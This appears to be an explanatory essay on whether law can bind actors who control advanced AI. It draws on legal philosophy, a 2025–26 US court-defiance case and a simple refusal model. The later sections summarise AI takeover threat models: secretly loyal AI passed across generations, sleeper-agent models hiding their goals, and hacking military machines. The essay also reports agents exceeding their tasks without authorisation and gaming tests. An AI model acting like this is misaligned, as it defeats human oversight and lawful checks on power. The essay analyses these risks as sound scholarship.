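# Whether Legal Safeguards Can Bind Actors Who Control Advanced AI

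## What it means for law to bind the powerful

Legal safeguards are rules that limit what people with power may do. They appear in constitutions, statutes, treaties, court orders and some company charters. Judges, officials, soldiers, police officers and ordinary citizens have always had to carry out these rules, and any of them could refuse a command that broke one. Governments and firms may soon be able to give much of that work to AI systems. Lawyers, political theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether law could still restrain whoever controls those systems.

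### Madison's parchment barriers

Doubts about whether law can bind the powerful are much older than AI. In *Federalist No. 48*, a 1788 newspaper essay urging New York to ratify the US Constitution, James Madison asked whether it was enough to define the powers of each branch of government on paper and rely on "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". The term "parchment barrier" is still used for a written limit on power that nothing makes the powerful obey.

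Most of the American states had relied on written limits to keep the branches of government separate, and Madison took his evidence from two of them. Virginia's constitution explicitly separated the legislature, the executive and the courts, yet judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their posts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature had decided many cases that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an official body called the Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the branches had kept to the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, and had violated the right to trial by jury. Madison concluded that written limits were not enough on their own, and that each branch needed some practical means of resisting the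 others. He most feared the elected legislature, which controlled public money and could hide its encroachments in complicated measures.

Madison went further in a letter to Jefferson of 17 October 1788. He favoured a bill of rights but had never thought its absence a serious defect, partly because experience showed that such declarations fail when people most need them. Overbearing majorities had broken them in every state. He wrote that oppression threatens wherever the real power lies, and that in America this power lay with the majority. If a rebellion frightened both the public and the government into suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". He thought repeated breaches in emergencies would then weaken the rule in ordinary times, so he advised against absolute prohibitions in doubtful cases.

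The letter also explains when a written charter can be effective. Madison reasoned that under a monarchy, the latent force of the nation is greater than the king's, so a charter of rights is useful as a standard for judging the king's acts and a signal for rousing and uniting the stronger side. Where the majority rules, it holds both political authority and physical force, and there is no stronger group to appeal to, though Madison still saw some use in a bill of rights as a rallying point if the government itself turned on the people. The value of a charter therefore depends on who would win a contest of force. A king with an army of machines might no longer be weaker than his nation, and a charter would then rouse people who could do little to stop him.

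### Obeying a rule and agreeing with it

A rule binds someone if it makes them act differently from how they would have acted without it.

A president gives evidence that a constitutional ban on closing newspapers is strong when he wants to close one, has the means, and holds back because of the ban. If he has no wish to close any, his good behaviour is no evidence of the constitution's strength. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) considers a harder case, asking why a popular president would accept constitutional limits on fighting a war that he and most of the country think vital.

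Law binds the powerful to the extent that it changes their conduct. This test is stricter than counting how often governments comply, since much compliance is conduct they would have chosen without the rule. A limit still binds to some extent if it only delays the forbidden act, makes it harder, or pushes the power holder into a milder version of it. Any motive counts, including fear of prison, fear of voters and habit, as long as the rule prompts it.

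Nobody can observe how a power holder would have acted without a rule, so whether the rule binds has to be inferred. The inference is safest when the power holder plainly wanted to do what the rule forbids, and weakest when the rule has shaped what they want. Madison thought that solemnly declared rights would gradually become part of "the national sentiment" and would counteract interest and passion. An official raised on such maxims may never consider breaking them. If the rule were repealed today, she would behave the same this afternoon, but if it were left out of schooling and professional training for a century, her successors might behave quite differently. Whether the rule appears to bind therefore depends on the period considered. An AI system that replaced her would lack the effects of that upbringing unless its developers had trained in something similar.

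### One court order and the people it needed

A court cannot carry out its own judgments. A ruling's enforcement chain consists of the people who must each act for the ruling to take effect, from judge to official to police officer. In the United States, for example, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the executive branch, which may be the party the court is trying to restrain.

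On 14 March 2025 President Donald Trump secretly signed an order invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom his administration had deemed gang members. According to Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry*, lawyers for the migrants sued the next day, and the case went to James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington. He was the first person who had to act, and although he could have waited, he called a hearing for 5 p.m. that day.

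The government's lawyer, Drew Ensign, was the next link, because a court learns what the government is doing, and the government learns what the court has ordered, largely through that lawyer. Ensign could not tell the judge whether deportations would take place that weekend. Two planes took off during a break in which he was to find out. Boasberg then ordered a halt to the removals from the bench and told officials to turn the planes round. A written order after the hearing added that they must not hand the migrants over to El Salvador. A lawyer in Ensign's position can pass such an order on faithfully, slowly or not at all. *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials* (Cole, 2026) reports that Erez Reuveni, then a Justice Department employee, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that a senior official had told colleagues the administration intended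 to ignore court orders.

After the lawyers, the question went to Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the government has since named as the person who decided not to bring the flights back. No one between her and the pilots stopped the flights either, and the passengers were imprisoned in El Salvador. By the counterfactual test, the court order did not bind that night, because the planes landed where they would have landed without it.

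A court can respond to disobedience by holding the offender in contempt. Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) distinguishes civil contempt, which uses fines or jail to make someone comply or to compensate the injured party, from criminal contempt, which punishes defiance after the fact and usually needs a prosecution and a trial. On 16 April 2025 Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt. The Supreme Court had already vacated his order on procedural grounds, but he held that everyone must obey a court order until a court reverses it. He said the government could avoid prosecution by taking custody of the deported men so that they could challenge their removal. Otherwise he would identify the officials responsible and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and if it declined he would appoint an outside lawyer to do so.

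He never got that far, because appeals judges are also part of the chain. By Law Dork's count, two Trump appointees on the appeals court halted him four times in a year. In the last ruling, in April 2026, Judges Neomi Rao and Justin Walker called the inquiry an abuse of discretion that intruded on national security decisions, and noted that the instruction not to hand the migrants to El Salvador appeared only in the written order. Judge Michelle Childs dissented. CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* quotes her view that contempt exists "to preserve and enforce our law", not to serve a judge's vanity. According to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026), the full appeals court reheard the matter for three hours on 29 September 2026, often seemed sceptical of the government, and gave no date for a ruling.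 Deciding whether a lower court has overreached is an appeals judge's job, so it would be unfair to say that Rao and Walker simply refused to enforce the law. A chain that includes appeals can stop for legal reasons as well as political ones.

Had the case continued, enforcement would have depended on more people. A government prosecutor could have declined to pursue it. The president could have pardoned anyone convicted, though his pardon does not cover civil contempt. If a judge had ordered an official jailed, the marshals, who work within the Justice Department, would have had to make the arrest. By law they must carry out all lawful court orders, and presidents have not so far told them to ignore a contempt order. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2018 survey which found that courts sometimes hold federal agencies in contempt but rarely fine or jail anyone, and that appeals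 courts often halt these sanctions when lower courts try to impose them.

A Pennsylvania case shows how awkward the arrangement can become. Immigration agents arrested Nain Vasquez Gonzalez about two months after he had won release through the courts. They used a photograph and facial-recognition software on their phones and would not look at his identification. In October 2026 a magistrate judge held three officials in civil contempt, including Attorney General Todd Blanche, and ordered them to pay Gonzalez's legal costs, according to Afram News' *Federal Judge Holds Trump Officials in Civil Contempt Over Unlawful Immigration Arrest*. Blanche runs the department that includes the marshals, so if the judge had wanted him jailed, she would have had to send his own subordinates.

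Some lawyers think the courts are stronger than they look. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, points out that judges can strip officials of immunity, fine them personally and impose professional sanctions before resorting to arrest, and can appoint their own deputies if the marshals refuse to act. But his argument that the marshals' legal duty overrides an illegal order from the president depends on them honouring their oath, and court-appointed deputies would have to honour theirs too.

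The law professors Trevor Morrison and Richard Pildes argue, in an essay cited in ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?*, that defiance of a court has to be sustained, and that more and more officials, perhaps including the marshals, must break the law themselves as it continues. A president therefore needs people's cooperation to keep defying an order, just as a judge needs it to enforce one.

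An episode in Colorado suggests that pressure on individual officials can work. Immigration officers there released detainees as judges had ordered, let them walk into a public area, and arrested them again moments later. After two hearings in November 2026, at which named officials had to testify under oath, the agency said it had dropped the practice. This account comes from RadarOnline's *Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge as Ruling Exposes Secretive Rearrest Policy* (2026), a tabloid article based on court papers, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, the officers complied with the release orders only in form until officials were questioned in person, which led the agency to stop the rearrests.

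### Who the power holders are

A power holder is a ruler, government, firm or small group with far more force or capability than those who would hold it to the law. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They also give a workable list of who might gain it through AI.

- **Heads of government.** They have usually depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them. Loyal AI systems might let them do without.
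- **AI firms and their suppliers.** By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.
- **Leading states.** A country far enough ahead in AI could override its rivals' defences, and with them much of the pressure that makes treaties worth keeping.
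- **Small groups inside any of these.** A few people might seize control of the most capable systems, or secretly give them a loyalty of their own.

Some AI systems, called agents, already pursue tasks through a series of their own actions. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026, points to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He writes that it showed agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither foresaw nor authorised. He says a larger change may come soon, in which states project force without the cooperation of soldiers or police.

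### Four positions

Views on whether law can bind those who control advanced AI fall into roughly four groups. Some hold that law fails once rulers stop needing people, because no one's refusal can hurt them anymore. Others hold that law rests on coordination and legitimacy, and that breaking the rules still harms even the most powerful because officials and citizens expect one another to keep them and believe they should. A third group would design AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, unlike AI henchmen, which serve their principal (the person or body they act for) whether or not the order is lawful. A fourth group holds that law will survive only if control of AI is divided among rivals able to check one another.

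The positions can overlap. Ball fears that the powerful may soon not need to bargain with society at large, and he seeks a remedy in a balance where no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. He does not want power spread as widely as possible, because he thinks a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people would also be out of balance.

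## What legal philosophers say about binding the holder of ultimate force

When Judge Boasberg threatened officials with contempt, he could at least point to a law that bound them. Some philosophers deny that any law can bind the person or body with final power in a state. They think the idea makes no sense, even if someone were ready to enforce the law.

### Bound only to himself

In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that civil law does not bind whoever holds final power. He called this holder the sovereign, which could be one man or an assembly. He argued that only the sovereign makes law and whoever makes a law can repeal it, so a sovereign can free himself from any law he finds troublesome. Hobbes reasoned that anyone who can be free when he likes is free already, and that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

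Some English lawyers wanted to divide sovereign power, leaving force with the king and justice with Parliament. Hobbes thought a state divided this way could not hold together, since justice would have no authority over force. He also thought that anyone given control over the sovereign would become the real sovereign. For example, he wrote that whoever has the right to dissolve a parliament has the right to control it. He believed sovereigns answered to God for breaking the law of nature, but not to their subjects.

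The argument assumes that the party bound by a rule is also the party able to cancel it, which is often false. The US Congress cannot release itself from the Constitution, because an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Hobbes could reply that final power then belongs to whoever can amend the Constitution, and the English jurist John Austin later built a general theory on that sort of reply.

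In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defined law in the strict sense as law "set by political superiors to political inferiors". He held that a law is a command backed by a threat of harm to anyone who disobeys. In his view, every independent society has a sovereign, a definite person or body whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys no one else. Because legal duties come only from a superior and the sovereign has no superior, the law cannot limit the sovereign. Austin granted that public opinion might hold a sovereign back, but he did not count that as law. Where a legislature was plainly under legal limits, he concluded that someone else was sovereign. In the United States, he thought it was the citizens who elect the state legislatures.

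### Hart's king and his son

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford professor of jurisprudence, spent several chapters of *The Concept of Law* (1961) criticizing this theory. In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, he first grants Austin the simplest case, in which a king called Rex has reigned for a long time. Rex gives orders backed by threats, and after some early trouble nearly everyone obeys, though they need not believe he has a right to be obeyed.

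Rex then dies, and his son Rex II issues his first order. No one has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, and the old habit of obeying the father does not even make it likely that people will obey Rex II. If law depends on habitual obedience, the country has no lawmaker until a new habit forms. Normally, though, a new king's first order is law at once, and it would still be law if he died an hour later, before anyone had obeyed him.

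Hart argued that Austin had left out the idea of a rule, in this case the rule that the eldest son succeeds. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, they share a habit, and nobody reproaches a neighbour who stays at home. Men who bare their heads in church follow a rule. They criticise a man who keeps his hat on and think the criticism justified. Hart said that a rule exists only if at least some members of the group see the conduct as a standard for everyone in it, an attitude he called the internal point of view. An outsider can record how chess players move the queen, but the players think it wrong to move it any other way. A rule can also cover people who have not yet come to power, which a habit of obeying one particular man cannot do.

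Austin's theory also has difficulty explaining why old laws remain in force. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although nobody in wartime England habitually obeyed George II. Hobbes had already answered that the lawmaker is the person by whose authority a law continues, whoever first made it. On his view, the present sovereign could repeal the old statute, so by leaving it alone he tacitly commands it.

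Hart thought that courts apply an old statute because it is already law, rather than the statute becoming law when they apply it. Courts can also distinguish a Victorian statute that nobody has repealed from one that Parliament repealed under Edward VII, without guessing what the present sovereign silently wishes. They rely on a rule about whose enactments count as law, and this rule covers dead lawmakers as well as living ones.

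### Limits that need no superior

A rule that gives a lawmaker his office can also limit him. Hart imagines a society whose accepted rule gives Rex the power to legislate but makes void any law that provides for imprisonment without trial. If Rex passes such a law, the courts will treat it as void, but he has not disobeyed anyone, because no superior forbade it. Hart called this kind of limit a legal disability rather than a legal duty. Austin had assumed that every legal limit must be a duty owed to a higher commander, so he concluded that the highest lawmaker could have no legal limits.

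Hart also considered Austin's idea that the voters are the sovereign behind the legislature. If they are, and nearly every adult can vote, then the bulk of the society habitually obeys itself. One could avoid this oddity by distinguishing people as private individuals from the same people acting officially as an electorate. But people become an electorate only through rules about who may vote and how. Hart called these rules "constitutive of the sovereign". They cannot be the sovereign's orders, because there is no sovereign until they exist.

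This is a strong reply to the claim that a legally limited sovereign is a contradiction, but it does not show that the limits will work. Hart's Rex may issue his void decree anyway, and its invalidity does little for a prisoner if the warders still lock him up. If a rule binds only when it changes conduct, the ban on imprisonment without trial binds Rex only if enough judges, clerks and warders act on it.

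### What officials have to accept

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart asks what these officials must have in common, starting with a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under an order from the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute allowed the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. No further rule makes it valid that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart calls this the rule of recognition, and says it exists only as a practice, in the way courts, officials and private persons actually identify the law. Parliament could not create it by statute, because the statute would need the rule to count as law.

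Hart set out two conditions that are together enough for a legal system to exist. Most people must generally obey the valid rules, and officials must accept the rule of recognition, along with the rules for changing laws and judging cases, as common public standards. Citizens may obey out of fear or inertia, but officials must treat their own and each other's departures from the standards as lapses. Hart thought that if each judge followed the standards only for his own part, without criticising colleagues who did not, there would no longer be a single legal system.

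In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart used a robbery to explain the difference between fear and acceptance. A gunman orders someone to hand over his money. The victim is obliged to pay because he fears what will happen if he refuses, but nobody would say that he has an obligation to pay. Hart thought Austin's theory of law described the same situation on a larger scale, with the sovereign in the gunman's place.

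*Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, a modern defence of the older view that Hart attacked, argues that state coercion is part of the definition of law and that Hart's case against this was unsound. Even if that is right, people have so far done the coercing, and they have needed a shared way of telling whose orders to carry out. Law therefore still needs Hart's rule of recognition as long as the force comes from people.

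### Effectiveness, emergencies and reciprocity

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, gave a different answer to the question of where validity ends. Lawyers can trace each rule back to the constitution, and perhaps that constitution to an earlier one, but eventually they have to presuppose that people ought to obey the first constitution. Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm. He added that it makes sense only where the legal order is by and large effective, so a law stays valid when someone breaks it, but a whole legal order loses its validity when people stop following it. Hart disliked talk of presupposed validity, which he compared to assuming, without being able to prove it, that the standard metre bar in Paris was itself a metre long. But he agreed that nobody has much reason to ask what is valid in a system that its society has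 abandoned.

Kelsen's test of legal validity favours whoever succeeds in taking power. In 1958 Pakistan's president abrogated the constitution and declared martial law, and within weeks the Supreme Court, citing Kelsen, held in *State v. Dosso* that a successful revolution makes its own law. The court overruled that decision in *Asma Jilani* in 1972, but only after the military ruler whose power was at issue had fallen. Kelsen meant to describe how lawyers think about validity, not to advise judges to approve coups. Still, a constitution offers little protection against a power holder who can discard it and quickly establish a new order that works.

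Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no constitution can list in advance every emergency, or everything an emergency may require, so someone has to decide when normal rules no longer apply. He thought whoever makes that decision holds the real power. Madison had feared much the same for habeas corpus during a rebellion. The Alien Enemies Act, which Trump used in 2025, also depends on a president's own proclamation that an invasion or similar threat exists, and lawyers still dispute how far a court may question that proclamation.

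Yet the emergency powers that Schmitt knew best came from a rule. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution gave them to the president and required him to revoke his measures if parliament demanded it. When parliament demanded that President Hindenburg revoke a decree in July 1930, he dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. Schmitt's supporters can fairly cite this failure of the limit. But Hindenburg could do it only because civil servants, judges and police went on treating the decree as law. Whoever decides on the exception still needs others to recognise his right to decide and to act on his decision.

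The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that law also places obligations on the ruler. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he, too, invented a king called Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. For example, some of his rules are secret, some change so often that nobody can follow them, and his officials ignore others. Fuller concluded that law involves a kind of reciprocity, in which the government tells citizens which rules to follow and assures them that it will judge them by those rules. In his view, if the government breaks this bond completely, citizens no longer have a duty to obey.

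In his review of Fuller's *The Morality of Law*, Hart replied that Fuller's eight requirements are principles for doing a job well, and that even poisoning has such principles. A ruler can publish clear, stable and cruel laws and apply them exactly. Fuller doubted that tyrants would do so for long, because secrecy and arbitrariness serve them better. The two men were partly arguing about different things. Fuller described what a ruler owes his subjects if he wants them to obey out of duty. This gives no reason for restraint to a ruler who only wants them to comply.

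### A state whose officials are machines

Hart's defence of legal limits depends on officials accepting them, and AI systems already do some official work. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with it, and that some federal judges have used it for research and drafting. People still make the decisions in these cases, but Kolt expects that AI agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

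Suppose a country has Hart's ban on imprisonment without trial, and AI systems decide its cases, keep its registers and run its prisons. If the ruler orders a hundred opponents detained without trial and the systems apply the constitution, they will treat the order as void and will not imprison the opponents. The ban would then bind him about as well as it would with honest human officials, and perhaps better.

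If the systems are instead AI henchmen, which apply whatever the ruler ordered last, the ban remains in the text, but the working test of law is now the ruler's word. On Hart's account this could still be a legal system, since his simplest example is a society where Rex's word is the only test of what is law. Its ruler would have no legal limits, like the sovereign in Austin's theory.

The ruler might also have the systems altered, so that after an update they treat detention without trial as valid when they had previously treated it as void. Hart's answer to Hobbes depended on the rule of recognition being beyond the sovereign's control. The rule existed in the practice of thousands of people, and a ruler who wanted to change it had to persuade, frighten or replace many of them, while others might object. If one person controls the systems that now carry on the practice, he can change the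 rule much as he would repeal a statute. He would then hold the position Hobbes described, that of a sovereign who can release himself from the law whenever he likes. Whether this can happen depends on who can alter the systems and whether anyone else would have to agree.

It is less clear whether a machine can accept a rule in Hart's sense. He did not require feelings. He said a sense of compulsion is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that people show acceptance by criticizing others, demanding that they conform, and admitting that such criticism of themselves is fair. An AI judge could do all of this, for example by reporting that another system had ignored a statute, or by correcting its own ruling when someone pointed out a mistake. But Hart also described a critical and reflective attitude behind this behavior, and because he was writing about human judges, he never had to ask whether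 that attitude was present.

Kolt applies the internal point of view to AI agents as subjects of law, and contrasts it with the outlook of Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the consequences of breaking the law. He thinks an agent that took the internal point of view would be very desirable, but calls getting systems to see themselves as duty-bound "a tall order". Measuring the difference between behaving lawfully and accepting the law would also be hard, because agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy the measurement and often recognise when someone is testing them. These doubts matter more for officials than for subjects, because Hart's legal system can survive citizens who obey only to avoid punishment, but not if all its judges are like that.

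Kolt expects AI agents in different legal roles to run on a handful of base models, the large systems that developers adapt for particular uses, so even agents that look different may make correlated mistakes. Ten thousand copies of one model would agree with each other far more reliably than human judges do. But Hart argued that agreement alone does not make a rule. People may all go to the cinema on Saturdays without following a rule that they should. For a rule to exist, someone must be able to notice a departure and call it wrong. If an update changes every copy at once, no system that applies the old standard will be left to flag the change.

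One could avoid these puzzles by treating the machines as equipment, like a filing system or a lock, and the people who instruct them as the officials. A country with fifty such people might still have a legal system if they held one another to the constitution. Hart gave no minimum number, and compared asking how many people must accept a rule to asking how many hairs a bald man may have. But if only one person remained, nobody could criticise his departures from the constitution, and there would be no common standard among officials. Unless the public accepted his right to rule, it would be in the position of the gunman's victim.

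Kelsen would find a legal order here more easily than Hart would. Kelsen's test is whether people by and large follow the rules, and automated policing could ensure that they do. Fuller's requirements might not be met. Kolt, who draws on them, warns that AI agents could change rules too fast for people to know them, reason in ways people cannot follow, or set standards that no human could meet. He writes that rules that adapted in real time would lack generality and publicity and "would cease to be law at all", leaving only arbitrary power.

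Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, doubts in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the ruler would stay in charge either. He uses "a-legality" for conduct that does not fit the categories of legal and illegal. When a company scrapes the internet for training data, he says, courts can ask whether it broke the law. He thinks they cannot sensibly ask this about the later decisions of an autonomous system, which is not a legal person and which sanctions cannot influence. He argues that governments lose power by building such systems into their own work, and that authoritarian governments are as vulnerable to this as democratic ones.

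Veitch overstates how helpless the law is. Courts can hold a developer or owner responsible without treating the system as a person, and Kolt points out that new statutes in California and New York already cover AI models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Veitch is more persuasive about a state that has handed over its courts and police to AI systems, because it would need those same systems to enforce any judgment against them. The systems might come to apply a test of law that no person had chosen. They would then be in the position of Hart's officials, and the ruler would be among those who merely obey.

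### Whose law it would be

Hart thought a society could have a legal system even if that system was bad for the people who live under it. Officials alone might hold the internal point of view while everyone else simply obeyed. Such a society "might be deplorably sheeplike", he wrote, and "the sheep might end in the slaughter-house". A state run by a few people through machines could be like this. Its controllers might scrupulously observe contracts, property rights and rules of succession among themselves, and these would be real law for them, while for everyone else the law would be a set of facts about what the machines will do.

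Hart points out in *Laws and Morals* that the dominant group in a slave-owning society could be morally sensitive to one another's claims while giving the slaves almost no protection. But he thought a government could impose rules on some people by force only if enough others accepted the rules voluntarily, because without their cooperation it would have no coercive power.

Hart traced this to the fact that people are roughly equal in physical strength. Because "even the strongest must sleep at times", nobody can dominate the rest for long without help. If some people were vastly stronger, he wrote, punishing them could not succeed, and the weak would have to submit to them on the best terms they could get. His example was international relations, where great inequality between states had kept law away from the issues they considered vital. Hart also wrote that a central government may oppress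 those "with whose support it can dispense", though until now every government has needed somebody's support.

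## The argument that law fails when rulers no longer need people

The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed before Hart that every government needs somebody's support. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that because force is always on the side of the governed, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true of the harshest military governments as well as the freest ones. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Several writers on AI now argue that machines could make Hume's remark false, and that the law would then no longer constrain rulers.

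Hume's "opinion" covered more than popular consent. Kingston University's *David Hume* summarises the kinds he had in mind as the belief that government is to the general advantage and the belief that someone has a right to power or to property. Guards could hold either belief about an emperor whom the public hated. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, quotes Hume's remark with "popular" added before "opinion", which makes it sound more democratic than it was. The difference matters because plenty of dictators have ruled without the public's consent, but a ruler who could also do without the guards would be something new.

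### Soldiers, taxes and clerks

Ball argues that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers whose wages or production funded it. He fears that rulers will no longer need to bargain with society because autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could do much of the officials' work, and the output of data centres could replace taxes. Elections could continue, but Ball warns that people can lose control of their lives "even if a piece of parchment says that they are free".

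Countries that live off oil or minerals offer a precedent for the point about taxes. Their governments often become less accountable because they do not depend on their citizens for money, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, would be both labour and capital. Its owners would therefore need few workers, and the bargain behind the social contract would erode.

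*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) contains the fullest discussion of officials. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only while the state and society are about equally strong. Bullock and colleagues add that free institutions are "not necessarily self-enforcing" and depend on historical and technological conditions that can change. They cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democratic states responded to the pressure of that period with social security and formal collective bargaining. If rulers and employers accepted those rules because they needed workers, the rules might not last once they no longer did.

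Human officials also bring their own motives and loyalties to work, and Bullock and colleagues doubt that AI agents would reliably have the same commitments. Officials use their judgment even in small matters. Police officers usually ignore a driver who rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, but in 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that did the same. An official who refuses an illegal order is using the same kind of judgment in a much more serious case. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to speed a shift towards agencies in which software decides most cases and few officials deal with the public. They think a handful of people will end up making the decisions if such a system is controllable and nobody deliberately builds in ways for many people to influence it.

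### How a few people could command the machines

The most detailed account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, a level they said was far beyond the systems of April 2025. They think such AI could help a small group, or even one person, to seize a state, including an established democracy.

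One way is to make the machines openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state, who is formally commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Existing military AI systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators, so robots that replaced those operators would need another way to judge whether an order is legal.

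Another way is to hide the AI's loyalty. A chief executive whose company had replaced its researchers with obedient AI could tell that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army that had followed every procurement rule bought weapons loyal to him. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought said in 2025 that such deception was still easy to detect, but expected detection to become harder.

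The remaining way to seize power is to have powerful AI that nobody else has. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer companies at the frontier, and automation to leave fewer people inside each company with access to its best systems. Someone in that position could hack into the state's military machines, or build new ones in factories with no workers to raise the alarm. They would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

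Mature democracies rarely have coups, Forethought argues, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines could replace those soldiers, so a coup would no longer require winning them over. After a coup, a ruler could also use machines to replace striking workers, and eventually the people who had helped him take power.

### The argument in steps

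Put together, these claims make an argument with five premises.

1. A law binds a ruler who wants to break it only if other people can make the breach fail or cost him too much.
2. People have been able to do this because rulers needed their work and their taxes.
3. AI will be able to replace enough of that work and revenue.
4. Rulers will be able to obtain AI systems that obey them even when the law forbids it.
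5. People whom rulers no longer need will have no other way to stop them.

It follows that the law will stop binding rulers who want to break it.

Only the first premise is conceptual. It follows from what it means for a law to bind someone, and it does not cover a ruler who keeps the law because he believes he should. The other four are empirical. The claim that rulers have depended on people is historical, and a later section covers the data on it. The claims that AI can replace people and that people will have no other recourse are forecasts. Whether rulers can get obedient machines depends partly on engineering and partly on who is allowed to write the machines' instructions.

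Ball relies mostly on the claim that AI can replace soldiers, taxpayers and officials, while Forethought gives much more attention to whom the machines will obey. The fifth premise gets less attention than it needs, because people who are no longer needed as workers might still have guns, foreign allies or capable AI systems of their own.

### A model of refusal

A small model shows how the second, third and fourth premises work together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

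Suppose a ruler orders the police to arrest the leaders of the opposition. Machines do a share *a* of the police work, and they always obey. Of the people who do the rest, a fraction *r* refuse. The ruler's remaining capacity is

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

and the order succeeds if this reaches a threshold *T*, the share of the work that he needs done. Let *T* be 0.6 and *r* be 0.5, so the ruler needs 60 per cent of the work done and half of the officers refuse. With no machines his capacity is 0.5 and the order fails. When machines do a fifth of the work, his capacity is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, and the order succeeds. The officers are just as willing to refuse as they were before.

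If a police force has 100 equal posts and an order fails only when more than 40 go unfilled, it always takes at least 41 people to stop the order. As machines take over posts, those 41 have to come from a smaller group.

| Posts held by machines | People left | Refusals needed | Share of the people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 20 | 80 | 41 | 51% |
| 40 | 60 | 41 | 68% |
| 50 | 50 | 41 | 82% |
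| 60 | 40 | 41 | impossible |

If a ruler's order takes 60 police officers to carry out, it succeeds once machines hold 60 posts, even if every remaining officer refuses. The police therefore lose their power to stop the ruler well before he can do without them altogether.

The ruler could reach 60 with fewer machines by choosing whom to replace. If he knows which 50 officers would refuse, he can give ten of their posts to machines. Those ten machines and the 50 willing officers make 60, so he needs half as many machines as he would if he replaced officers at random. The number who refuse might also fall as machines spread, because refusing an order is dangerous and fewer officers will take the risk if they can see that the order will be carried out anyway.

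The model treats all police work as interchangeable, but if the machines depend on a few technicians for repairs, those technicians could stop all of it by walking out. The threshold would also vary, and might be low if the rest of the army stayed in barracks but much higher if the public fought back.

The argument depends most on the assumption that machines always obey. If half of them refused illegal orders, as half of the officers do, the ruler's capacity would stay at 0.5 no matter how many he bought, and if all of them refused, buying more would reduce his capacity.

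### Why a law against automation might not help

A parliament worried about this could limit machines by law to a tenth of police work. In the model, the order to arrest the opposition would then fail, because 45 of the remaining 90 officers would refuse it. But the limit is itself a law, and someone has to enforce it when the ruler orders more machines. The people who could do so are the same judges, officials and police officers whose power the machines are reducing. If machines are doing more than a fifth of police work before these people act, they can no longer enforce the limit.

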